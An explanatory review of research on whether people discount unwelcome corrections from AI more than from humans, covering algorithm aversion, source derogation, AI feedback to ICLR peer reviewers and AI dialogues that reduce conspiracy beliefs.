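# Do people discount unwelcome corrections from AI more than from humans?

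## What would it mean to discount a correction because it came from an AI?

A chatbot may tell a user that a news story is false, or that an essay does not support its conclusion. Researchers in psychology, economics and communication have run experiments on whether people take such messages less seriously from a machine than from another person, and the results conflict.

Suppose an office worker, Dana, circulates a draft and gets the comment, "The figures in your second chart do not support your conclusion." The comment could come from a colleague or from a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. The wording and the chart are the same in both cases. If Dana rechecks her figures for the colleague but not for the chatbot, she is responding differently because of the source.

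An *unwelcome correction* tells someone that a belief, a piece of work or an action of theirs is wrong, when they would rather it were right. *Discounting* a message means changing one's mind or behaviour less in response to it because of who sent it. The *source label* is what researchers tell participants about who wrote a message, whether or not it is true.

Discounting is not the same as disagreeing. If Dana would reject the point about the chart from anybody, she is discounting nothing. Nor is it always a mistake, since a person who has seen chatbots misread charts has a reason to give them less weight. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, uses a small economic model to separate doubt about a machine's ability from plain dislike of it. An evaluator reads an answer, learns whether a human or an algorithm wrote it, and approves it when

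E[q | s, g] ≥ c(g)

Here q is the quality of the answer, s is the impression the answer itself makes, g is the kind of author, and c(g) is the evaluator's penalty for approving work from that kind of author. An evaluator who thinks algorithms are less able than people starts by expecting a lower q, but clear evidence that the answer is good can overcome that expectation. If the evaluator just dislikes algorithms, c(g) is higher for them, and better evidence doesn't change it.

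### Belief, behaviour and ratings of the source

Researchers can look for discounting in three measures. Belief change is how much a person's stated belief shifts after the message. Behaviour is what the person then does, such as redrawing the chart. A source rating is how trustworthy, fair or competent the person says the source is. Ratings may not match behaviour, since Dana might call the chatbot clueless and still fix her chart, or praise her colleague's fairness and leave the chart unchanged.

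*People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,308 Americans. In one, 1,003 people read answers to questions about global warming, migration and similar problems, written by either a human expert or ChatGPT, with or without the author being identified. In two more, with 501 and 800 people, everyone read ChatGPT's advice on a personal goal such as quitting smoking, but only some were told that an AI had written it. People who knew the author was an AI rated it as less competent, but they did not rate the text lower and were no less inclined to share it or, in the experiments on personal goals, to follow it. Those two experiments did not test a human label, and they measured whether people intended to follow the advice, not whether they did.

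Customer research shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 943 results from 327 studies that compared robots, chatbots or algorithms with human staff. It reports each difference as a correlation, with negative values meaning that people responded worse to the machine. The average was −0.135 for perceived competence, −0.227 for perceived warmth and −0.193 for broader appraisals of the agent. The averages for what customers actually did ranged from −0.014 to −0.038, and none differed significantly from zero. So a study in which people say they trust an AI critic less does not show that they ignore it.

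### Weight of advice

When the belief is a number, researchers have a standard way to measure how far a message moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins and then hears an estimate of 80. If their final answer is 50, it has moved by 10 out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. If their final answer is 60, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. Staying at 40 gives a weight of 0, and moving to 80 gives a weight of 1. If people end at 60 when a human gave the advice and at 50 when an AI gave the same advice, the AI label has reduced the weight of advice by 0.25.

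The measure requires numerical estimates and is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. For criticism of an essay or of someone's conduct, researchers have to use other measures, such as agreement scales or counts of revisions.

People give too little weight to advice from almost everyone. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), note that someone who hears one randomly chosen person's estimate should generally move halfway towards it, a weight of 0.5, but that people typically move only 30 to 35 percent of the way. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, puts the figure at 32 percent when the description of the adviser suggests low quality, 37 percent when it is neutral, and 48 percent when it suggests high quality. A weight of 0.35 for an AI's advice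 is therefore a sign of prejudice against AI only if a human adviser of the same apparent quality would have got more.

### Why the words have to stay the same

Comparing how well real corrections from AIs and people work would help someone choose between a chatbot and a tutor, but it cannot show that people discount a correction because it came from an AI. A chatbot's message may be longer, more polite and better argued, and it arrives within seconds. Any of these differences could change how people respond, and could hide an effect of the source or be mistaken for one.

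*Me vs. the machine?*, a set of studies on personal advice, found that participants were averse to AI advice when asked about it in the abstract. When they read actual advice, they rated the AI's as better in quality, more effective and more authentic than the human advice, but the gap was smaller when they knew ChatGPT had written it. A researcher who compared only the real messages might have missed the label's effect and concluded that people have nothing against AI advice.

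A *source-label experiment* avoids this by giving everyone comparable messages and randomly varying only the stated source. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Half were told that the figure was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and half that an algorithm had computed it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm simply averaged the estimates. The mean weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one, and the label must account for the gap because nothing else differed.

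A label conveys more than whether the source is a machine. "An algorithm" may suggest expertise, while "another participant" may suggest none. The comparison would be different if the human were a doctor, and Logg and colleagues point out that there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves. Any result of this kind has to be interpreted in light of which human was used for comparison.

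### Two comparisons

Suppose now that people estimate how well they did on a test. They then read an assessment that puts them either twenty points higher or twenty points lower, under a human's name or an AI's. The higher figure is welcome and the lower one is not. Here are two sets of invented results, as average weights of advice:

| Pattern | Message | Human label | AI label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
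| General distrust of AI | Welcome | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| General distrust of AI | Unwelcome | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Distrust that grows with bad news | Welcome | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Distrust that grows with bad news | Unwelcome | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In both patterns, people give an unwelcome message less weight when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a human. Under general distrust, they give the AI's message 0.10 less weight whether it is praise or criticism. Under growing distrust, the gap between AI and human is 0.15 larger for unwelcome messages than for welcome ones. Statisticians call this difference between the gaps an interaction.

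An experiment with only one of the two comparisons can easily mislead. Under general distrust, an experiment that tests only the AI may find that the weight people give its corrections falls from 0.50 for good news to 0.30 for bad, and researchers may attribute the drop to the source being an AI. But the weight people give a human's corrections falls by the same 0.20, because of motivated reasoning, people's habit of judging evidence by whether they want its conclusion. An experiment that tests only bad news can establish that people discount the AI's corrections more than the human's, but not that unwelcomeness contributes to the difference.

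The gap could also shrink when the news is bad. Many people use the rule of thumb that machines are neutral, consistent and accurate (the machine heuristic), and they may find a verdict easier to accept from a neutral source. Gelbrich and colleagues found a similar pattern among customers, who penalised machines less when the outcome was unfavourable, such as a refused loan or a failed service. This held for robots, chatbots and algorithms. The comparison usefully covers both sources and both kinds of news, but a customer who is refused a loan loses something without having to admit a mistake, unlike someone who is corrected. The finding also comes from comparing different studies, and studies of bad outcomes may differ from the rest in other ways.

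### When a study finds no difference

Many experiments on AI sources find no significant difference between the AI and human labels. This does not establish that the labels work equally well. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero, and a small or noisy study can produce unsurprising data even when there is a real difference.

Gelbrich and colleagues pooled 17 results on customers' own behaviour, such as how accurately they completed a task, and found an average correlation of −0.038. The standard error was 0.090, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.21 to 0.14. Despite this null result, the true effect could be zero, a modest advantage for the machine, or a penalty for it larger than the −0.127 they found on average across all responses.

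To argue for equality, a researcher has to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything bigger. This is called an equivalence test. Böhm and colleagues set their threshold at one percent of the variation in people's answers. They treated the two conditions as practically equivalent when the test succeeded and called the evidence inconclusive when it failed. Few findings of "no difference" deserve much confidence without such a test or a narrow interval around the estimated difference.

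### What people do with advice from machines

Research on advice from machines is much older than chatbots. Logg and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reported in 1954 that simple formulas often predicted better than clinical experts, and that the experts did not welcome this finding. The phrase *algorithm aversion*, meaning that people rely less on advice because it comes from a machine, caught on after a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. The paper found this aversion only among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, who avoided it even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. People who had not seen it perform chose it more often than a human's judgement.

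Prahl and Van Swol (2016), in *The Computer Said I Should*, found the same sensitivity to error. Their participants forecast schedules for hospital operating rooms over 14 rounds, with help from either "an advanced computer system" or a person with experience of the work. Participants trusted the two about equally until the adviser gave bad advice in round seven. They then quickly stopped using the computer's advice, but were much more forgiving towards the human. This might matter for corrections, because someone who is sure of being right will see a correction as the adviser's error. But the advice in this experiment really was bad, and nobody had to reject it to protect their pride.

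The 2019 experiments by Logg and colleagues popularized the opposite term, *algorithm appreciation*, which means relying more on advice because it comes from a machine. The effect in the photograph task appeared again when 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm, 0.21 for other people) and when 286 people predicted how attractive a stranger would find a date (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 academic researchers guessed the result of the dating experiment, they wrongly predicted, on average, that participants would rely more on the advice labeled as human, by 0.14.

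Logg and colleagues found two limits to algorithm appreciation that bear on corrections. It weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's, and a correction always conflicts with the recipient's own judgement. People who made forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to help explain why some experiments find that people are averse to AI and others find that they prefer it. Coders rated each setting on whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task, and whether people feel the task calls for attention to them as individuals. Where AI seemed more capable and personal attention seemed unnecessary, people preferred AI by 0.27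 standard deviations. In all other settings they preferred humans, by 0.50. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions for preferring AI. Diagnosing skin cancer does not, even though AI does it well, because patients want someone to consider their own case.

People can also disagree about whether the same task calls for personal attention. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of résumé screening, which a recruiter may see as impersonal sorting and an applicant as a judgement on them. Corrections probably also differ in how much personal attention they need. Correcting a wrong sum needs none, whereas criticizing how someone treated a friend seems to require it.

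The effects vary considerably around the averages. In a check that left out eight outliers, Qin and colleagues estimated that even in the settings most favourable to AI, the effect in a new study could plausibly range from −0.14 to 0.67. The studies they analysed also date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and only one of the included articles mentions negative feedback in its title. The framework is therefore a reasonable guide to where people want AI, but it is much less certain how well it predicts what they do when AI tells them they are wrong.

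Jin, Yang and colleagues, in *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, found that people who had to decide whether to take advice generally preferred a human's, while bystanders who only judged its content showed no significant preference. The American Marketing Association, in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, gives the example of health plans, which people adopt more readily when a human recommends them but rate just as highly from an AI when they don't have to act on them. The preference for humans was also weaker when the matter had little personal relevance. Someone who receives a correction has to decide whether to accept it, and the matter usually concerns them personally, so on this account an AI should be at its greatest disadvantage when it corrects people. Experiments in which onlookers rate criticism of somebody else may therefore understate how much people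 discount corrections from AI.

Aversion to AI has also declined. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, which fell close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in studies that more closely resembled real life. Antoniou's own experiment fits the trend. Participants judged whether answers to five economic questions were correct, believing that either human economists or AI chatbots had written them, and did not systematically favour the humans. However, the answers were not about the participants, and nobody had to give up their own view to accept one.

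## How do people explain away criticism, and does a machine make that easier?

People who want to keep a view can do so by finding fault with whoever challenged it. Psychologists call this *source derogation*. Dana, the office worker whose chart someone complained about, might tell herself that the critic is biased or incompetent, has a motive for criticising her, does not understand her case, or caused the problem.

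All five excuses imply that the bad verdict would have arrived even if her work had been good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure how much protection that offers. Suppose Dana starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that her chart is misleading. She believes that her critic objects to 80 percent of misleading charts and to 10 percent of sound ones. Once the critic objects, the probability that her chart is misleading should rise to

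(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

If she decides that this critic objects to 40 percent of sound charts, the same objection raises her estimate only to 0.33. If she thinks the critic objects to sound and misleading charts equally often, her estimate stays at 0.20.

Dana is reasoning well if she is right about how often the critic raises false alarms, but she is engaged in motivated reasoning if she raises her estimate because she dislikes the verdict. Her reaction to praise can reveal motivated reasoning. If she calls the chatbot clueless when it faults her chart, she shouldn't be pleased when it praises the next one, because a critic that can't tell good charts from bad ones is no more reliable when it approves than when it objects.

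Ordinary reasoning, as well as wishful thinking, can make people lopsided in this way. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, review research on why people take credit for good outcomes and blame bad ones on something else. They conclude that motives and ordinary reasoning often work together. Someone who expected to do well has reason to be surprised by a bad result and look for an outside cause, even if their pride is not at stake. In the example, Dana's initial confidence in her chart already makes a false alarm more plausible.

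### Which excuses fit an AI

A machine should be harder to accuse of bias than a person. Under the machine heuristic, people expect a program to treat everyone alike, so Dana can't easily think it is biased against her. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may resist an AI less because they may see it as a neutral outsider that isn't competing with them.

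How far this applies to chatbots is uncertain. Ballot and colleagues point out that the idea grew out of work on automated news recommendation, which is quite different from holding a conversation with a chatbot. Bad experiences and bad press may also have changed what people assume about chatbots. In *How do people react to AI failure?*, Jones-Jang and Park (2023) add that the same cue can prompt different assumptions depending on the person and setting.

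An AI should also be harder to accuse of having a motive. A colleague may want Dana's job or still be annoyed about last month's meeting, while a chatbot has no career to advance, and people may see less intent to persuade in what it writes. But a suspicious reader can attribute the motive to the company that built it instead. Jones-Jang and Park describe earlier research in which people shifted blame from an AI to the organisations and developers behind it. Similarly, a political correction from a chatbot could look like the opinion of the firm that trained it.

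Incompetence is a more promising excuse for dismissing a machine's criticism. Jones-Jang and Park argue that people expect machines to perform consistently and are especially disappointed when they fail. In their first experiment, 541 American adults read about either a patient who died after brain surgery or a lawsuit that they had lost. Some read that a human surgeon or jury was responsible, and others that an "AI Robot" was. On a five-point fairness scale, the average rating was 2.72 for the humans and 2.28 for the AI.

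That gap reflected two opposing effects. Participants' views of how consistently the AI had performed lowered its fairness ratings, while their belief that it had less control over the outcome raised them. These were imaginary cases in which something had plainly gone wrong. But when an AI tells someone that they are mistaken, the two disagree about which of them is wrong, and the AI looks incompetent only if the recipient decides that the mistake is the AI's.

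The excuse that the critic doesn't understand the case applies best to an AI, and it is often true. A colleague might know that the client asked for a particular chart, but a chatbot given only the draft would not have that information. The excuse also fits the finding by Qin and colleagues that people prefer humans for tasks that seem to call for individual attention. If it is the main reason people discount corrections from AI, the discount should be largest for corrections of personal conduct and should shrink when the AI shows that it has taken the details of the case into account.

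Blaming the critic for a bad result works only if the critic helped produce it. Dana could use this excuse if the chatbot had helped draw the chart, but not if it had only read the finished draft. Even if it had helped, people might not blame an AI much, because they think it has little control.

A machine is also less accountable than a person, and ignoring it has fewer consequences. A colleague who raises a false alarm may be embarrassed later, so Dana has some reason to think the colleague considered the objection before raising it. The colleague may also ask why Dana has not changed the chart. A chatbot usually does not follow up, so people might change their behaviour less for an AI even if they believed it just as much.

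### Whether people want an excuse

People might have more excuses for dismissing criticism from a machine but less desire to use them. In politeness theory, which studies how people protect each other's standing in conversation, a correction can hurt a person's wish for approval (positive face) or their wish to be free to choose (negative face). Damage to either is called *face threat*. According to Ballot and colleagues, a threatened person starts to treat the conversation as a competition, belittles the source and then rejects the message as well.

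*Reactance*, a closely related idea, is the irritation and counterarguing people show when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to think or act as they like. Ballot and colleagues cite research in which reactance fell when the source gave fewer social cues, and other research in which people worried less about the impression they made when a computer was evaluating them. A chatbot cannot look down on the person it corrects or tell their coworkers about the mistake. On this theory, people should accept its corrections more easily than a person's. Ballot and colleagues predicted this, but participants in their experiment rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their social image.

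One possible reason is that being corrected by a machine can itself be insulting. A person may accept that a senior colleague has the right to judge their work but not that a program does. The threat then comes from being judged by a program at all, so the AI's lack of feelings or status does not reduce it.

Theories of persuasion also disagree about how much the source label matters when people care a great deal about the subject. In the older dual-process theories, people who care about an issue examine the arguments closely and pay less attention to who is making them, so the label should matter least for the most personal corrections. Ballot and colleagues contrast this with a newer theory of communication between humans and machines, in which people who care about an issue use the source as one more piece of evidence, so the label should matter more.

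### Praise and blame from early computers

Experiments from the 1990s suggested that people apply many of their social habits to computers, even when they know no person is involved. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave one of three kinds of feedback. Some participants received praise they believed reflected their performance, some received praise they knew was unrelated to it, and the rest received plain feedback without praise.

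The people who received empty praise felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those who received plain feedback. They responded much like the people who thought their praise was sincere. According to Dana's chart, praise that would have come regardless of performance should not have affected how well they thought they had done. No human gave feedback in this experiment, so Fogg and Nass relied on earlier research to compare the results with human flattery. They also tested only praise. If people are bad at discounting empty praise and quick to doubt criticism, an AI's praise will influence them more than its corrections do, but the same might be true of a human's.

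People may also be less inclined to look for a motive behind criticism when it comes from a machine. *AI's Honey Trap* (Mishra, 2024) revisits an experiment published in 2006 on praise and blame from a computer. People often look for a hidden meaning in a teacher's feedback. Warm praise for an easy task, for example, can suggest that the teacher has a low opinion of them. Mishra's participants took the computer's praise and blame more at face value. This supports the idea that people look for motives less in a machine's feedback, although the software of that time was far less humanlike than a current chatbot.

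Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, studied when users blame a computer for failure and when they credit it for success. When the researchers gave the computer a "personality" like the user's own, people were less likely to blame it for failure and more likely to share the credit for success. The self-serving bias therefore depended on what the machine was like, not only on its being a machine. But the computer was working with these people, not assessing them, so the experiment provides direct evidence about the last of the five excuses and only indirect evidence about the others.

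### Blaming a teammate or a computer

King's College London's *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024) describes a more recent experiment, which tested whether people process bad news about themselves differently when they share the result with a human. The researchers gave 426 students a computerised quiz and paired each of them with either a person who had taken the same quiz or a "virtual robot". The students received feedback on how their team had done, then assessed their own performance and their partner's. Later they could swap to another randomly selected partner before assessing performance again.

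Students with a human partner gave more weight to good feedback than to bad, and ended up overconfident. Those with the robot gave similar weight to both and held more accurate beliefs. This suggests that the robot made criticism harder to explain away.

The students with human partners had room to misjudge a shared result, but they overestimated their partner's ability as well as their own instead of simply blaming the partner. This made them reluctant to swap even when a replacement might have been better. Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, the economists who ran the study, had presented an earlier version under the title *No one to blame* (2018).

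The "robot" that replaced the teammate in Coutts, Gerhards and Murad's *What to Blame?* (2024) was a "random fundamental", meaning a quantity set by chance. It had no intelligence and gave no criticism. In a further experiment, they found that people distorted their beliefs more when outcomes came from human actions, so the contrast is between people and chance more than between people and AI. Murad suggests in the university's account that overconfidence may be less of a problem for employees who work with a robot or an AI tool. That goes well beyond the evidence, because a real AI tool, like a colleague, has strengths and weaknesses that people can misjudge.

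When people suspect a computer of distorting their feedback, they do use that as an excuse. Mayer, Schröder and colleagues (2026), in *Causal attributions shape the formation of novel ability self-beliefs*, asked German university students to estimate things such as the heights of houses and the weights of animals. After each estimate, the students saw how they had supposedly done against 350 others. In two of the four categories, the researchers warned them that the computer might have altered the score, and asked each time whether they thought it had. In fact, the researchers had set all the scores in advance, regardless of the students' answers.

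The 64 students in the analysis were more likely to suspect tampering when a score was worse than they expected (p = 0.029). This tendency was stronger among students with higher self-esteem. Mayer and colleagues then estimated how far each score moved the students' beliefs about their ability. Leaving out an adjustment for extreme scores, their model is

new expectation = old expectation + α × (score − old expectation) × (1 − s)

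Here α is the learning rate, the share of the gap between score and expectation that the student closes. The term s is zero when the student accepts the score as genuine, and it averaged 0.51 when the student thought the computer had altered the score. Suppose a student expects to beat 60 percent of the others and is told that they beat only 40 percent. With the median learning rate for bad news, 0.24, their expectation falls by 4.8 points if they accept the score and by about 2.4 points if they think the computer altered it.

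The excuse halved the effect of the feedback. The students generally learned more from bad news than from good, with a median learning rate of 0.24 for scores worse than they expected and 0.11 for better ones. Mayer and colleagues did not tell any students that a person might have altered the scores, and the students might have used that excuse just as readily.

### Scientific reviewers who received AI criticism

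Peer reviewers are an interesting group to criticise because they are experts who have just judged somebody else's work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, gave reviewers LLM feedback on a large scale for its 2025 meeting. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which five LLMs read a submitted review alongside the paper and looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, the system posted its suggestions privately. The reviewers knew that an LLM had written the suggestions and could ignore them.

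The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and used another 22,364 as a control group. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. This comparison slightly favours the feedback, because the first figure leaves out reviews that the system rated as needing no suggestions and reviews for which its suggestions failed quality checks. Even if nobody revised any of those, the share for all the selected reviews would be 22.4 percent, so the AI's criticism clearly led some experts to revise their reviews.

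The system made 69,836 suggestions, and reviewers adopted 17.7 percent of them, according to an LLM that compared the reviews before and after. Reviewers who revised at all adopted about two thirds of the suggestions they had received. Two AI researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. These cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of their suggestions. At least some of the reviewers who ignored the feedback therefore probably passed up a real improvement.

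For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. Forty of the 51 said they had intended to revise, and 29 (57 percent) said they had done so. That is about twice the rate in the trial, so the volunteers were probably more engaged than reviewers in general.

Reviewers complained most often that the suggestions were generic. They compared them to a checklist and said that the AI did not engage with the substance of the paper. One said that it had missed an action he had already recommended and told him to add others that were no help. Another said that the advice to give authors more actionable comments was redundant, and that he was confident in his own review and saw no reason to believe the AI over himself. One reviewer said that he had not revised his review out of laziness.

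A few reactions look more like face threat. One interviewee, who had considered his review finished and did not want to reopen it, said, "I don't like this AI. It's like a critic." He expected senior reviewers to be even less receptive and to wonder why an expert would need such advice. Chen and colleagues did find that more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30). Similarly, professional forecasters in experiments by Logg and colleagues relied less on an algorithm than lay people did. But experienced reviewers may also write reviews that need less revision, and the correlation comes from a small sample, with several other characteristics also tested.

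The reviewers quoted by Chen and colleagues said they ignored the feedback because the AI was incompetent or had failed to understand the case, which are the excuses that fit an AI best. None of the quoted reasons was that it was biased or had a motive of its own. The reviewers may well have been right. The system was designed to improve how they expressed their judgements, and many of them wanted help with the judgements themselves. Chen and colleagues also found that reviewers could acknowledge that the tool had made their reviews clearer and still not think it very useful. On average they rated the feedback 3.88 out of 7 for being constructive, not significantly different from the neutral midpoint.

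The criticism was also fairly mild. The feedback was typically about how to make a comment "more actionable". It seldom included claims that a reviewer had misread the paper, because Thakkar and colleagues required the system to support any such claim with a direct quotation. Reviewers who revised mostly added detail or clarified their wording. One told Chen and colleagues that he had changed some language but not his decisions. People might respond differently to AI feedback that their verdict on a paper was wrong.

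Neither study had a group that received feedback from a human, so we can't tell from them whether reviewers discounted the criticism because it came from an AI. Reviewers might ignore a colleague's suggestions just as often, especially when they arrive after the work is done and near a deadline. Reviewers also did not see the feedback as coming purely from an AI. In an example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the email came from the conference's associate program chair and stated that the chair had posted feedback. The chair's authority may have led some reviewers to take the suggestions more seriously than if a chatbot had sent them. An experiment that labeled the same feedback as coming from either an AI or a named human editor could separate these influences.

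## Do people give up false beliefs less readily when they know an AI is correcting them?

People who believe a conspiracy theory usually have reasons ready and have often heard objections before, so their beliefs are a harder test of AI corrections than the wording of a peer review. At least three research teams have had the same LLM argue with every participant while varying who participants thought they were talking to. One team found no difference, another found that people changed their minds much less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and a third found that the LLM was more persuasive when presented as a human expert than as an AI, but not when presented as an ordinary person.

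### How a debunking dialogue works

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) introduced the method that all three teams adapted. A participant describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing and the evidence for it. An LLM condenses the description into one sentence, such as "The moon landings were faked", and the participant rates their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers leave out participants who rate it below 50, because those participants have no belief to give up.

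An LLM then argues against the theory for a few rounds, replying to the person's own reasons. If someone finds it suspicious that the flag on the moon seemed to fly without wind, the LLM can explain that a rod along the top edge held it out. Afterwards, the participant rates the same sentence again. A control group talks to the LLM about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, so the researchers can subtract any change that comes from answering twice.

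The dialogues reduced belief by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. In the first experiment, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points, but the drop was 3.8 points when the researchers told the LLM to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In the second, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. A single tailored message achieved an estimated 79 percent of the full dialogue's effect.

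The results also suggest that the AI can reduce belief without seeming neutral or friendly. Belief fell by 9.1 points when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when they presented the conversation as a debate. Neither figure differed significantly from 10.9. However, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half the effect, so they could have missed moderate discounting of the AI.

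Trust in AI did make some difference. Costello and colleagues pooled data from 2,594 people in three experiments and found that each extra point of trust, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a further 2.1-point drop in belief. People with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average) still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group. But everyone in these experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and people who distrust AI may also distrust human experts.

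The reasons people gave for not changing their minds have the same limitation. Participants whose belief had not fallen complained that the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence, and some said it was untrustworthy or biased. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) quotes transcripts from the 2024 experiments. One participant told the chatbot, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it could not recognise nuance and believed whatever anyone wrote down. These are clear examples of source derogation that accuse the AI of incompetence rather than malice, but a believer could just as easily call a human critic naive.

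### Beliefs tied to prejudice and party

Some conspiracy theories are part of how people see their own group and its enemies, which may make them harder to give up than a theory about the moon landings. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, including the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some of them discussed their belief with an LLM that argued against it. Others talked with the LLM about working from home, or read a short statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any counterarguments.

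The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation (95 percent interval 10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.3 points more than the bare statement (6.4 to 12.1). The second difference suggests that participants did not lower their ratings only to look less prejudiced, because the statement should then have had a similar effect. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and was 70.3 about a month later.

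The dialogue worked less well for people with the most antisemitic beliefs. On average, it did not make participants view Jews more favourably, but it raised favourability by 7.3 points among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found a similar willingness to reconsider among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The AI's arguments reduced their confidence more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong did, and the people who had been most convinced changed the most. Attachment to a group therefore does not stop people from accepting an AI's correction. Neither experiment included corrections labelled as coming from a person, so neither shows whether people would have accepted those more readily.

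### The same dialogue under two labels

People usually know when they are talking to a chatbot, so they learn little from a label saying it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Even without a label, at least 98 percent realised it was an AI, and a prominent label made practically no difference to how much the chatbot changed their views. To test whether people discount an AI's correction, researchers therefore have to convince some participants that the AI is a person.

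Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had participants talk to an LLM and told them it was either an AI or an "expert". They also varied whether the LLM wrote in a neutral or a human-like style. Of the 955 people in the analysis, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and 449 discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. After two rounds of conversation, belief had fallen by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference to either drop (all p-values were above 0.25).

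The experiment could have missed a true gap between the AI and expert labels of probably no more than 3.8 points, based on a rough calculation from the published statistics. The estimated difference between conspiracy theories and other beliefs has a margin of error of 2.4 points, and the margin for the labels should be similar if the AI and expert groups were about equal in size. A p-value above 0.25 then means that the estimated gap between the labels was less than 1.4 points, and adding the margin of error gives 3.8. For conspiracy theories alone, which made up about half the sample, the limit could be as high as 6 points.

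Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. It favours a model without the label or writing style by about 518,000 to 1. This is weaker evidence against a label effect than the ratio suggests, because the more complicated model has six extra terms, including every combination of label, style and type of belief. The ratio is only about nine to one per term on average.

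*Artificial Influence?*, a 2025 preprint by Natasha Goel and colleagues, reports a study of 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief. Everyone who received a correction talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds, but their partner was labelled as ChatGPT, an expert, or another survey participant who disagreed with them. The expert label reduced people's certainty significantly more than the fellow-participant label, while the ChatGPT label did not. This suggests that people listen to experts more than to an AI, although these results don't directly compare the two. The results also give no sign that people discount an AI compared with an ordinary person.

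Ballot and colleagues' final sample was 554 people from the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some debated the theory for three rounds with an opponent they knew was an AI. Others thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The same LLM wrote the replies in both groups, and a second LLM reworded them to sound more human. To make the supposed human opponents believable, the researchers added delays and backstories, and ran the experiment only during office hours.

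Belief fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and 12.9 under the human label, and rose by 0.8 in a control group that discussed the fire service. Relative to that group, belief fell by 7.88 points under the AI label (95 percent interval 5.35 to 10.42) and 13.76 under the human label (10.47 to 17.05). The drop was 5.88 points smaller under the AI label than under the human label (2.58 to 9.17), or 0.30 standard deviations, and this gap did not depend on which of the three human roles people encountered.

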